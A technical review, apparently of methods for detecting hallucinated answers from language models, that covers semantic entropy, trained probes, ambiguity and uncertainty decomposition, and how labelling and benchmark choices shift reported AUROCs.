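| Second model | AUROC, second model's probe alone | AUROC, both probes | Weight on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first model's probe only) | – | 0.825 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

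When the second model was large, nearly all the weight went to its probe, so much of the gain may come from that model's greater knowledge. Results with small models suggest that using a second model from a different developer also helps, but the differences are slight and come from one question set.

Probes with these AUROCs still miss many repeated errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 37% of repeated errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and one with an AUROC of 0.83 would catch about 52%. In the example with 620 unanimous answers, the better probe would flag 31 of the 60 errors along with 56 right answers.

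### Training the model to vary its answers

The remaining approach changes the answering model. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* trained models to express one answer in many ways. One version paired each training question with several paraphrases of the right answer. The other used DPO, with a list of varied paraphrases as the preferred response and a repetitive list as the rejected one.

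All the paraphrases in a set mean the same thing, so the training does not directly teach models to change their answers. The idea is that a model that knows the answer will vary only the wording, while one that is guessing will also vary the meaning. After the first kind of training, semantic entropy rose overall, but more for wrong answers than for right ones. With the false-alarm rate held at 20%, the test missed 19.0% of the wrong answers on NQ-Open, down from 33.7%. On SQuAD it missed 22.4%, down from 30.3%.

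Some of the improvement came from standard fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.732 before fine-tuning, 0.803 after standard fine-tuning with one answer per question, and 0.805 after training on paraphrases. DPO alone reached 0.807, and both methods together reached 0.839.

The paraphrase training also made the models less accurate on TriviaQA. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 69% to 61%, and Qwen's from 59% to 52%. This makes the AUROC harder to interpret, because the new errors may be unstable and easy to detect, which would raise the AUROC even if the test still missed the old repeated errors. DPO alone kept accuracy on TriviaQA steady or raised it slightly, and it improved the AUROC in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

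The study didn't report how many of the errors that had been identical in all ten runs began to vary after training, so it is unclear how much the method helps with repeated errors. It probably helps most when the model is guessing but has settled on one guess, and least when the model has learned a false statement as firmly as a true one. Only testers who can retrain the model can use the method.

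## Correct answers that the checks flag

A consistency test flags a question whenever the samples disagree, even if every sample is right. How often it flags correct answers this way depends largely on what users ask. A check against a source text instead flags true claims that the text doesn't mention.

### Why right answers vary

Some questions can be read in more than one way. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) examined questions from NQ-Open, the set of real Google searches that Farquhar and colleagues also used. Over half were ambiguous, for instance because they could refer to more than one event or person. One question is about the size of a jury, and the accepted answers are 6, 7, 12 and 15. The number depends on the country, the court and the kind of case. For example, criminal trials have 15 jurors in Scotland and 12 in England.

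A clear question can also have several correct answers. For example, Elsa and Anna are both correct answers to "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has only one correct answer, insulin, but several drugs are correct answers to "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?"

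Correct answers can also differ in how specific they are. A model could correctly say that the actress Judi Dench was born in "Yorkshire" or in "York". Two-way entailment puts these answers in separate clusters, as it did with the BSkyB dates.

Finally, some tasks are open-ended, such as writing a poem or naming a team. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) treats open questions with a clear meaning as a separate class and does not score their answers for quality, because no finite answer key could cover them.

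Benchmarks can hide false alarms of this kind. If the answer key for the jury question listed only 12, a grader would mark 15 as wrong, and a test that flagged the question would get credit for catching an error.

### Two sources of disagreement

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the question or the world, and epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Kang and colleagues explain that better training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Usage varies, though. Tomov and colleagues study only cases where no clarification would narrow the answers to one, while other researchers include unclear wording. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "aleatoric" for the randomness of the model's sampling.

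Semantic entropy can't distinguish the two kinds. Suppose a tester draws ten answers to the jury question and ten to a question about when Karin Ahlmark, an invented chemist, was born. The correct answer to the second question is 1913.

| Question | Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Wrong samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people are on a jury? | 12 six times, 6 three times, 15 once | 0.90 | 0 |
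| When was Karin Ahlmark born? | 1911 six times, 1913 three times, 1909 once | 0.90 | 7 |

Tomov and colleagues define the two parts with a formula:

total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

In this formula, p is the model's distribution over meanings and p\* is the true distribution, which divides the probability among the right answers. The aleatoric part is H(p\*), the entropy of the true distribution. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the model gives less probability to the right answers. If the model's probabilities for the jury answers match the true ones, the aleatoric part is 0.90 and the epistemic part is zero. For the birth year, the aleatoric part is zero because only one answer is right, and the epistemic part is −ln 0.3, or 1.20.

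### What ambiguity does to the scores

When a question has exactly one right answer, entropy is provably linked to ignorance. If no answer has a probability above 0.6, the right answer's probability is at most 0.6, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty is at least −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Tomov and colleagues show that low entropy makes ignorance unlikely, though not impossible, if the model is accurate on average and often confident.

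Both results fail when more than one answer can be right. The true distribution of answers might match the model's exactly, whatever the model's is, which makes the epistemic part zero. Or the only right answer might be the one with the lowest probability under the model. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic part is at least ln K. No formula that uses only the model's answer distribution can tell these cases apart, however many samples the tester draws.

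To measure how serious the problem is, Tomov and colleagues needed questions whose true answer distributions were known. They took 468 questions from MAQA, a set of clear questions with several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and counted how often English Wikipedia stated each answer. For the Frozen question, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33. They call the resulting sets MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*.

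The next table averages their results over three models, each in a base and a post-trained version. The measure is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the larger epistemic part gets the higher score. As with AUROC, random scoring would give 0.5.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Small neural network reading hidden states | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
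| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Showing the model an earlier answer (explained below) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Many methods did worse than chance on the most ambiguous questions. The problem was also worse with larger models. Semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Small models' answers often vary because of guessing, but a large model may give different answers because it has learned several correct ones.

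These figures probably overstate the problem for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is wrong. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, yet its epistemic part is about 0.9 because it never gives "Anna". The post-trained models behaved similarly, giving a single answer to most questions, including many with several right answers. Such a model raises fewer false alarms, even though its distribution is further from the true one.

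Studies that predict errors directly find less damage from ambiguous wording. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.780 on AmbigQA, and adding correct labels for which questions were ambiguous raised it only to 0.783. *MAQA* (2024) found that AUROCs fell much more on its own multi-answer questions than on AmbigQA's. Its explanation is that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer. Questions with several true answers therefore seem to be a bigger problem than ambiguous ones.

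### Clarifying the question and sampling again

If the disagreement comes from unclear wording, it should disappear when the wording becomes clear. Hou and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2024, and Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, built on it:

1. A language model writes up to ten clarified versions of the question, each with a different interpretation.
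2. The model under test answers each version several times.
3. The average entropy within each version is the epistemic part.
4. The entropy of all the answers pooled together, minus that average, is the aleatoric part.

One example is the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", where "who" could mean a team or a player. If the model always names the New York Yankees for the team and Yogi Berra for the player, its answers differ only between the two versions of the question, so all of the disagreement counts as ambiguity.

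The calculation below uses the two earlier questions, with five invented answers for each version. The birth-year question has only one interpretation, so its two versions are paraphrases.

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | All answers together | Average within versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury size | England: 12 five times | Scotland: 15 five times | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Ahlmark's birth year | 1911 three times, 1913 twice | 1911 three times, 1913 twice | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

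With so few answers, random variation can look like ambiguity. If the birth-year answers had split four to one in one version and two to three in the other, the last column would show 0.09, although the question is clear. The method also counts variation among several true answers as ignorance. No clarification of the Frozen question favours Elsa over Anna, so the answers still differ within each version, and the method counts that difference in the epistemic part.

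Walha and colleagues followed the same steps but replaced the clusters with embeddings and used von Neumann entropy, the measure behind kernel language entropy. They call this spectral decomposition because it uses the eigenvalues, or spectrum, of the table of similarities.

The experiment tested how well the aleatoric part of the uncertainty separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. AmbigInst is a synthetic set of instructions, nearly half of which ask the model to sort a list. The first four columns of the table are AUROCs, and the times are for Phi-4 on AmbigQA.

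| Method | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 4 |
| Clarification with clusters (Hou and colleagues) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 140 |
| Spectral decomposition | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 32 |

Semantic entropy is nearly useless for finding ambiguous AmbigQA questions, as the theory would suggest. The spectral method works well on the synthetic instructions, though the researchers adjusted its similarity setting for that set, and it is much weaker on real questions. The AmbigQA test used 200 questions, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, and the spectral method's lead over the older clarification method on that test could be due to chance.

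The spectral method needed 57 answers per question on average and took nearly eight times as long as semantic entropy with ten answers. It still ran faster than the cluster version, probably because that version runs an entailment model on up to 1,596 pairs of answers.

Walha and colleagues showed that total uncertainty predicts wrong answers well, but they did not evaluate the epistemic part on its own, which is what a tester would use to decide whether a flag is real. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of total uncertainty was 0.92 for Phi-4 and 0.85 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for semantic entropy. For this test, the clarification prompt asked for five paraphrases, so the method drew 50 answers across five wordings instead of ten from one. The gain may come from rewording and extra samples, so it doesn't show that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps.

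*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates ambiguity from a question's plausible interpretations alone, arguing that answers can be redundant or even misleading as signs of it. This takes less compute because the system doesn't generate dozens of answers to a question it may end up asking the user to clarify. Simply asking a model whether a question is ambiguous is less promising. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* reports that earlier methods based on prompting mostly did no better than random guessing. Newer models may do better, but a tester should check this on labelled questions.

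### Showing the model an earlier answer

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a different test in 2024. It puts one of the model's earlier answers into the prompt and measures how much the next answer depends on it. The earlier answer should have little effect if the model has learned the subject, but otherwise the model may repeat it.

The score is the mutual information between the first and second answers. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. If the second answer is independent of the first, the score is 0. If the second repeats the first 80% of the time, the score is 0.19, and if it always does, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. Ordinary entropy is 0.69 in all three cases, so the method adds information that entropy doesn't provide.

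The score also depends on assumptions about how models react to prompts. Tomov and colleagues consider these unrealistic, citing research on what models do when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned. The score has a mathematical problem too. A model given "Elsa" in the prompt might supply the other name, "Anna", and vice versa. The second answer then depends completely on the first, so the score is again 0.69, even though the model has learned both names. A repeated error scores zero, as it does with semantic entropy.

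In tests by Tomov and colleagues, the method did about as well as semantic entropy on all three question sets, so it was little better than chance on MAQA\*. Their version drew ten answers and then computed the probability of each answer after the model had seen another. That can take up to about 100 additional short runs, and the service has to provide token probabilities. The extra computation is hard to justify given these results.

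Comparing different models has a similar weakness. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a score that adds disagreement between similar models to a model's disagreement with itself. The score identified unreliable answers better than other measures across ten tasks. But if one model always says "Elsa" and another always says "Anna", and both answers are correct, their disagreement still raises the score. This may be why the three-model method was the best on TriviaQA and the worst on MAQA\*.

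### Recognising a false alarm and changing the question

Since no score reliably separates the two kinds of uncertainty, a tester should read the clusters for a sample of flagged questions. A flag is probably a false alarm if all the answers could be true together, or if each is right under some reasonable interpretation. Answers that state their own conditions, such as "12 in England", also suggest a false alarm. A short list of plausible answers isn't enough to show one, because G12C and G12D are both real KRAS mutations but sotorasib targets only G12C. If a source text is available, the tester can check each cluster against it.

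The most useful experiment is to add the missing detail to the question and sample again. If the answers now agree, the wording probably caused the flag, although the answers may all repeat the same error. If they still disagree, the model may lack the relevant knowledge, or the question may have several answers. The clarification prompt that Walha and colleagues used lists useful things to look for: unclear references, several properties of the same thing, missing times or places, more than one valid type of answer, and undefined terms. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) automates part of this search by dividing the aleatoric uncertainty among the words and phrases of the question.

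| Reason for the disagreement | Original question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Several interpretations | How many people are on a jury? | How many jurors sit in a Scottish criminal trial? |
| Several true answers | What is one essential component of the fire triangle? | What are all three components of the fire triangle? |
| Different levels of detail | Where in England was Judi Dench born? | In which English city was Judi Dench born? |
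| Open-ended task | Suggest a name for our team. | None: leave it out of the consistency test |

When a question has several correct answers, the tester can ask for the full list so that there is only one complete answer, but the comparison then has to ignore the order of the items. For an open-ended text that contains facts, the tester can check the individual claims instead.

In a live product, the system shouldn't silently choose an interpretation, because it may answer a question the user didn't ask. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* distinguishes visibly incomplete questions from those that only someone who knows the subject would recognize as ambiguous. The system can do little more than ask for details when a question is visibly incomplete, but for the other kind it can offer specific choices, such as a criminal trial in England or in Scotland. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*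 (2023) proposes that the model first try to write an unambiguous version of the question and then answer that. Showing the user this version would make a wrong guess easy to correct.

In their answering prompt, Walha and colleagues told their models never to call a question unclear and to guess if necessary. That suits an experiment that needs short answers to compare, but in a product it would suppress the reply "It depends on the country", which may be the best answer to the jury question.

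## How the checks compare when tested on the same data

Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, but other researchers testing the same method have found values near chance. Several recent studies run many detectors on the same answers and labels and show that much of this disagreement comes from how researchers set up their tests. A detector here means any method that gives an answer a risk score without checking it against a source text. The verifiers on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard do check against a source text, so their scores don't belong in the same ranking.

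### How researchers test a detector

1. A model answers a few hundred or a few thousand questions that have reference answers. It usually gives one answer at a low temperature and several samples at a higher one.
2. A grader compares the low-temperature answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong.
3. The detector gives each question or answer a risk score without using the label.
4. The researchers compute the AUROC from the scores and labels.

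Each step can distort the result. The prompt in the first step affects how long the answers are and how much they vary. In the second step, the researchers must decide how to treat refusals. If refusals count as wrong, a model that says "I don't know" in every sample has an entropy of zero, so its refusal is counted as a missed error even though it didn't mislead anyone.

Labelling errors matter more. If they are unrelated to the detector's scores, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and b the share of answers labelled right that really are right. Then

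measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

When a and b are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74. But labelling errors can also raise the measured AUROC if they depend on something that also affects the detector's score, such as the length of the answer.

In the third step, researchers can give a detector help it wouldn't have in actual use, for instance by using the test labels to decide whether a high score means danger or safety. In the fourth step, testing on a few hundred questions leaves a wide margin of error.

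### Labels based on shared words

Many studies have labelled answers right or wrong by their word overlap with a reference answer, a shortcut that *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined in detail. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It divides the length of this sequence separately by the length of the answer and the length of the reference, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results. The study counted an answer as right if it scored at least 0.3, a threshold from earlier work.

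This rule rejects many right answers because they are long. "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" shares one word with the reference "1813" and scores 2/13, or 0.15. A right answer of n words that includes a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), so the rule rejects any such answer of six words or more. The rule also accepts some wrong answers, such as "23 episodes", which scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

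Three people graded 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to questions from NQ-Open. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.142 with the word-overlap labels and 0.723 with labels from a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But when word overlap labeled an answer wrong, people agreed only 40% of the time, compared with 74% for the judge. These figures are consistent with people accepting about 130 answers, of which word overlap rejected about 100 and the judge about 24. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably agree better with people on ordinary answers.

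On the full set of NQ-Open questions, Mistral's accuracy was 8% when measured by word overlap and 39% when measured by the judge. The next table shows how the choice of labels affected several detectors' average AUROCs over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with a prompt that asked for brief answers and gave no examples. Eigenscore measures how much the model's hidden states vary between samples, and eRank measures how spread out they are within one answer.

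| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Mistral-7B, word overlap | Mistral-7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Average length of the samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

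Under the word-overlap labels, answer length alone beat every real detector because the labels depended on length. In another experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers added no information, but four repeats raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

Semantic entropy came first for both models under the judge's labels. The largest fall was in perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop by dividing by the lower value, but relative to the original value the drop is 31%. On the same questions, the AUROC of eRank, which the researchers had adapted as a detector, fell from 0.925 to 0.678.

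With the better labels, length still performed nearly as well as semantic entropy when the prompt included five examples. Semantic entropy averaged 0.773 on Llama and 0.732 on Mistral, while the best of three length measures reached 0.751 and 0.713. Without examples, the gap was larger, at 0.07 to 0.08.

Wrong answers tend to be longer, perhaps because a model elaborates on its first mistake. Refusals may also contribute, because the study counts them as wrong and a sentence explaining that the model lacks information is much longer than an answer like "Paris". When the prompt included examples, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions.

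Semantic entropy also rises with answer length, with a correlation of 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral, so length may explain part of its success. A tester can check this by computing the AUROC of answer length on the same labels, which takes almost no compute. A detector that needs ten extra samples is hard to justify if it does no better than length.

### Results by type of task

Most detector studies use short factual questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets that also cover summaries, maths, code and tool use. The team tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, drawing five samples per question at temperature 1. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers and left out refusals.

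The next table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT appears in its entailment and BERTScore versions. The trained probe, SAPLMA, learns from labelled answers.

| Task | SelfCheckGPT, entailment | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (eight sets) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
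| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| One-sentence summaries | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| School maths | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Problems that apply a theorem | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

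Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, did better than semantic entropy on most tasks and about as well on the rest. Its best result was on tool use, where the model has to write an exact call to a program. There are few ways to word a given tool call, so a low token probability probably reflects uncertainty about the content rather than the wording.

Semantic entropy does much worse in these results than in *The Illusion of Progress*, even with the same model and question source. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, *The Illusion of Progress* reports 0.83 and Li and colleagues report 0.71. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

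Another likely cause is that the benchmark converts each sample's log-probability into a weight, apparently without adjusting for length. Suppose two long solutions reach different answers and have log-probabilities of −40 and −50. The first gets 99.995% of the weight, so the entropy is almost zero even though the answers disagree. This would distort the entropy most on long outputs, which may be why semantic entropy did so badly on school maths. Semantic entropy also seems to compare whole solutions on those problems, while the voting method of Wang, Wei and colleagues compares only the final answers.

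The results for code are the least reliable in the table. GPT-4o-mini labelled the programs by comparing them with reference solutions instead of running them, so it may have rejected working programs that took another approach. One of the two code sets, HumanEval, had only 33 test items.

The benchmark also uses the test labels to choose the direction of each score, so no detector can have an AUROC below 0.5. With 33 items, a detector with random scores would average nearly 0.6 under this rule. Small differences between AUROCs just above 0.5 therefore mean little, especially on the smaller sets.

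Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on one GPU with a 3-billion-parameter model. For 100 questions, perplexity took 4.5 seconds, while semantic entropy and both versions of SelfCheckGPT took about 440 seconds. Nearly all the extra time went into generating five more answers per question, since comparing them took at most about a tenth of a second. Generating the five answers in parallel would narrow the gap.

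In these timed runs, perplexity and the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT both averaged an AUROC of 0.77, and semantic entropy averaged 0.64. The trained probe was nearly as fast as perplexity but averaged only 0.58, probably because it had about 60 training examples per dataset. It did far better in the full benchmark, so a tester with only a few dozen labelled answers shouldn't expect the probe to match its results in the table.

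### When nearly all the samples land in one cluster

Newer commercial models can be harder to test for consistency. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini). They used seven datasets, most with 150 to 200 usable examples, and normally drew ten samples at temperature 1. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the dataset.

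The main reason is that the samples rarely disagreed, at least according to the clustering. Among the wrong answers, the share whose samples all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries. This limits what semantic entropy can achieve, because a wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one. If a share s of the wrong answers has zero entropy, then

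AUROC ≤ 1 − s/2

The limit is about 0.81 for s = 0.39 and 0.505 for s = 0.99. Any threshold above zero also misses those answers, so on the summaries the test could flag at most 1% of the errors unless it flagged everything.

Some of these wrong answers must be repeated errors, but the clustering method probably created others. Pawar and colleagues compared answers by their embeddings, using seven similarity cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.95, five of them at 0.90 or lower. Hoche and colleagues found with another embedding model that the similarity between contradictory answers can easily exceed such cut-offs. One wrong answer in the finance set gave "December 15, 2021" instead of 2022, the kind of difference that embeddings often miss.

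Von Neumann entropy, which uses the same embeddings without a cut-off, supports this explanation. On GPT-5.4, it had an AUROC of 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on amounts read from pictures of handwritten cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for standard semantic entropy. The samples did differ in ways related to errors, and the clusters hid those differences. On GPT-4.1-mini, however, von Neumann entropy reached only 0.47 and 0.58 on these two sets. The study did not include a test of clustering with an entailment model, so it doesn't show how semantic entropy would perform on GPT-5.4 with better clusters.

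### Adding token probabilities

Pawar and colleagues tested three new scores that use the token probabilities of all the samples. The first, TopK, requires no training:

TopK = average of Hᵢ + variance of ℓᵢ

For sample i, Hᵢ is the average entropy over the most likely candidates for each token, and ℓᵢ is the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose. The TopK score rises when probability is spread across several candidate tokens and when ℓᵢ varies between samples. GPT-5.4's service returned only one candidate per token, which makes Hᵢ zero, so for that model TopK measures only the variation in ℓᵢ.

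The other two scores need labelled answers from the same kind of task. Gated uses a semantic score when the samples form at least two clusters. When they form only one, it uses a classifier trained on token features, such as the smallest gap between the two likeliest candidates. One weakness is that the semantic score and the classifier have different scales. The smallest positive entropy for ten samples is 0.33, while the classifier gives a probability between 0 and 1, so a question on which all the samples agree can rank above one on which they differ.

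Stacked avoids this problem by giving one classifier both kinds of information for every question. It compresses all the features to at most 15 numbers, then fits a logistic regression.

The next table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4. It includes CoCoA, which multiplies an answer's uncertainty by its disagreement with the samples, without length adjustment. For Gated and Stacked, it uses the versions that correct semantic entropy for unseen meanings.

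| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| AmbigQA | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Long regulatory documents (30 items) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
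| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Across the 26 usable combinations of model and dataset, Stacked had the best or tied-best AUROC in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and the purely semantic scores in one. The best version of Stacked was also within 0.05 of the leader in 20 of the 26. But choosing the best of its three versions after seeing the results makes Stacked look a little better than it would be in use.

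The 95% intervals also overlapped heavily. On the finance and law questions, for example, Stacked's interval for GPT-4.1-mini ran from 0.67 to 0.82 and TopK's from 0.66 to 0.81. On SQuAD, length was usually the feature that best separated right from wrong answers, so Stacked may have learned the dataset's format.

Token probabilities don't solve the problem of repeated errors. When all the samples fell into one cluster, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. Even so, 21% to 56% of these wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had a lower TopK score than the median right answer, meaning that the model gave them consistently and with high confidence.

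The best method also depended on how many false alarms the tester could accept. At false-alarm rates of 1% to 3%, TopK caught the most wrong answers on AmbigQA and HotpotQA, Stacked on SQuAD and the finance and law questions, and Gated on the cheques. At higher rates, CoCoA caught the most on AmbigQA.

Raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% greatly increased detection on the finance and law questions, SQuAD and the cheques, but hardly helped on the financial summaries or the long documents. The paper plots the detection rates but doesn't give the exact figures. As a rough guide, if the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 9% of wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 24% at 5% and 47% at 15%.

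### Whether other settings would have helped

Pawar and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 3 to 20. Ten samples gave the highest average AUROC on the text datasets, but the best number differed between datasets, and more samples did not reliably help.

The effect of temperature was just as uneven. On AmbigQA, the average AUROC of the Stacked versions was highest (0.70) at a temperature of 0.5 and fell to 0.46 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71 over the same range. The share of HotpotQA questions with only one cluster fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, so more questions had differences in meaning between answers that the semantic features could use.

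Using more candidates per token helped when a single date or amount decided whether the answer was right. On the finance and law questions, going from one candidate to three raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72 for TopK and from 0.63 to 0.74 for Stacked. Stacked's AUROC didn't change on SQuAD. It therefore helps to know how many candidates a service returns before choosing a method that depends on them.

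Results can also vary between runs that are meant to be the same. Pawar and colleagues generated a second set of answers with GPT-4.1-mini, and TopK's AUROC on the financial summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.31. The setups may have differed slightly, but one run with 171 examples is a poor basis for choosing a detector.

### Languages with less training data

Language models make more mistakes in languages that are rare in their training data. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors also get worse in these languages. It used four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Some questions asked for the capitals, countries and official languages of places, and others were multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities. In one example, Llama 70B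 correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German but answered incorrectly in Hindi and Bengali.

The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less data, but the drop in the detectors' AUROCs was often several times smaller, and some AUROCs were higher than in English. Probes that read the model's internal states did better than SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, but probes trained only on English did poorly in the other languages. Adding training examples in the target language largely fixed this.

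For the questions about places, Datta and colleagues marked an answer right if it contained the reference text. This rule agreed with human judgments in over 95% of cases in English and over 88% in the other languages. If the extra labelling errors in the other languages were unrelated to the detectors' scores, they would have lowered the AUROCs there, so the real drop in AUROC outside English may be even smaller than measured.

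Unflagged answers can be less reliable in one language than in another even when a detector's AUROC is stable across languages. For example, a detector might flag 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in both English and Bengali. If 20% of all the English answers are wrong, 11% of the unflagged ones are wrong. If 70% of all the Bengali answers are wrong, 54% of the unflagged ones are wrong.

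### Why published AUROCs run from chance to 0.8

Each row of the next table changes one part of the test and keeps most of the others fixed. The values are for semantic entropy, except the higher value in the check row, which is for von Neumann entropy.

| What differs | Higher AUROC | Lower AUROC | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (Mistral-7B, NQ-Open) | 0.84 with word overlap | 0.73 with a language-model judge | *The Illusion of Progress* |
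| Questions (Llama-3.2-3B) | 0.79 on TriviaQA | 0.54 on TruthfulQA | Li and colleagues |
| Answering model (AmbigQA) | 0.71 for GPT-5.1 | 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B | Pawar and colleagues |
| Way of comparing answers (GPT-5.4, cheques) | 0.77 with graded similarity | 0.50 with clusters | Pawar and colleagues |
| Kind of error (average of four models) | 0.88 on varying errors | 0.46 on repeated errors | Tan and colleagues |

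Changing any one of these can move the AUROC by 0.1 to 0.4, so results as far apart as 0.5 and 0.8 can both be correct. Several of them affect the AUROC partly by changing the share of wrong answers that have zero entropy. For example, a model is likely to repeat the misconceptions in TruthfulQA in every sample, which gives those wrong answers zero entropy.

Given the limit above, Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.79 means that, on average, at most 42% of the wrong answers had zero entropy. Their models dated from 2023 and answered without the passages that came with some of the questions, both of which encourage guessing. Tan and colleagues found that larger models give fewer wrong answers that change when the question is repeated, but about as many that stay the same, so the share of wrong answers with zero entropy probably rises as models improve. A study can also raise this share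 through its choice of answers to test. Huang and colleagues probably did this when they reported an AUROC of 0.51, apparently on answers chosen for high confidence.

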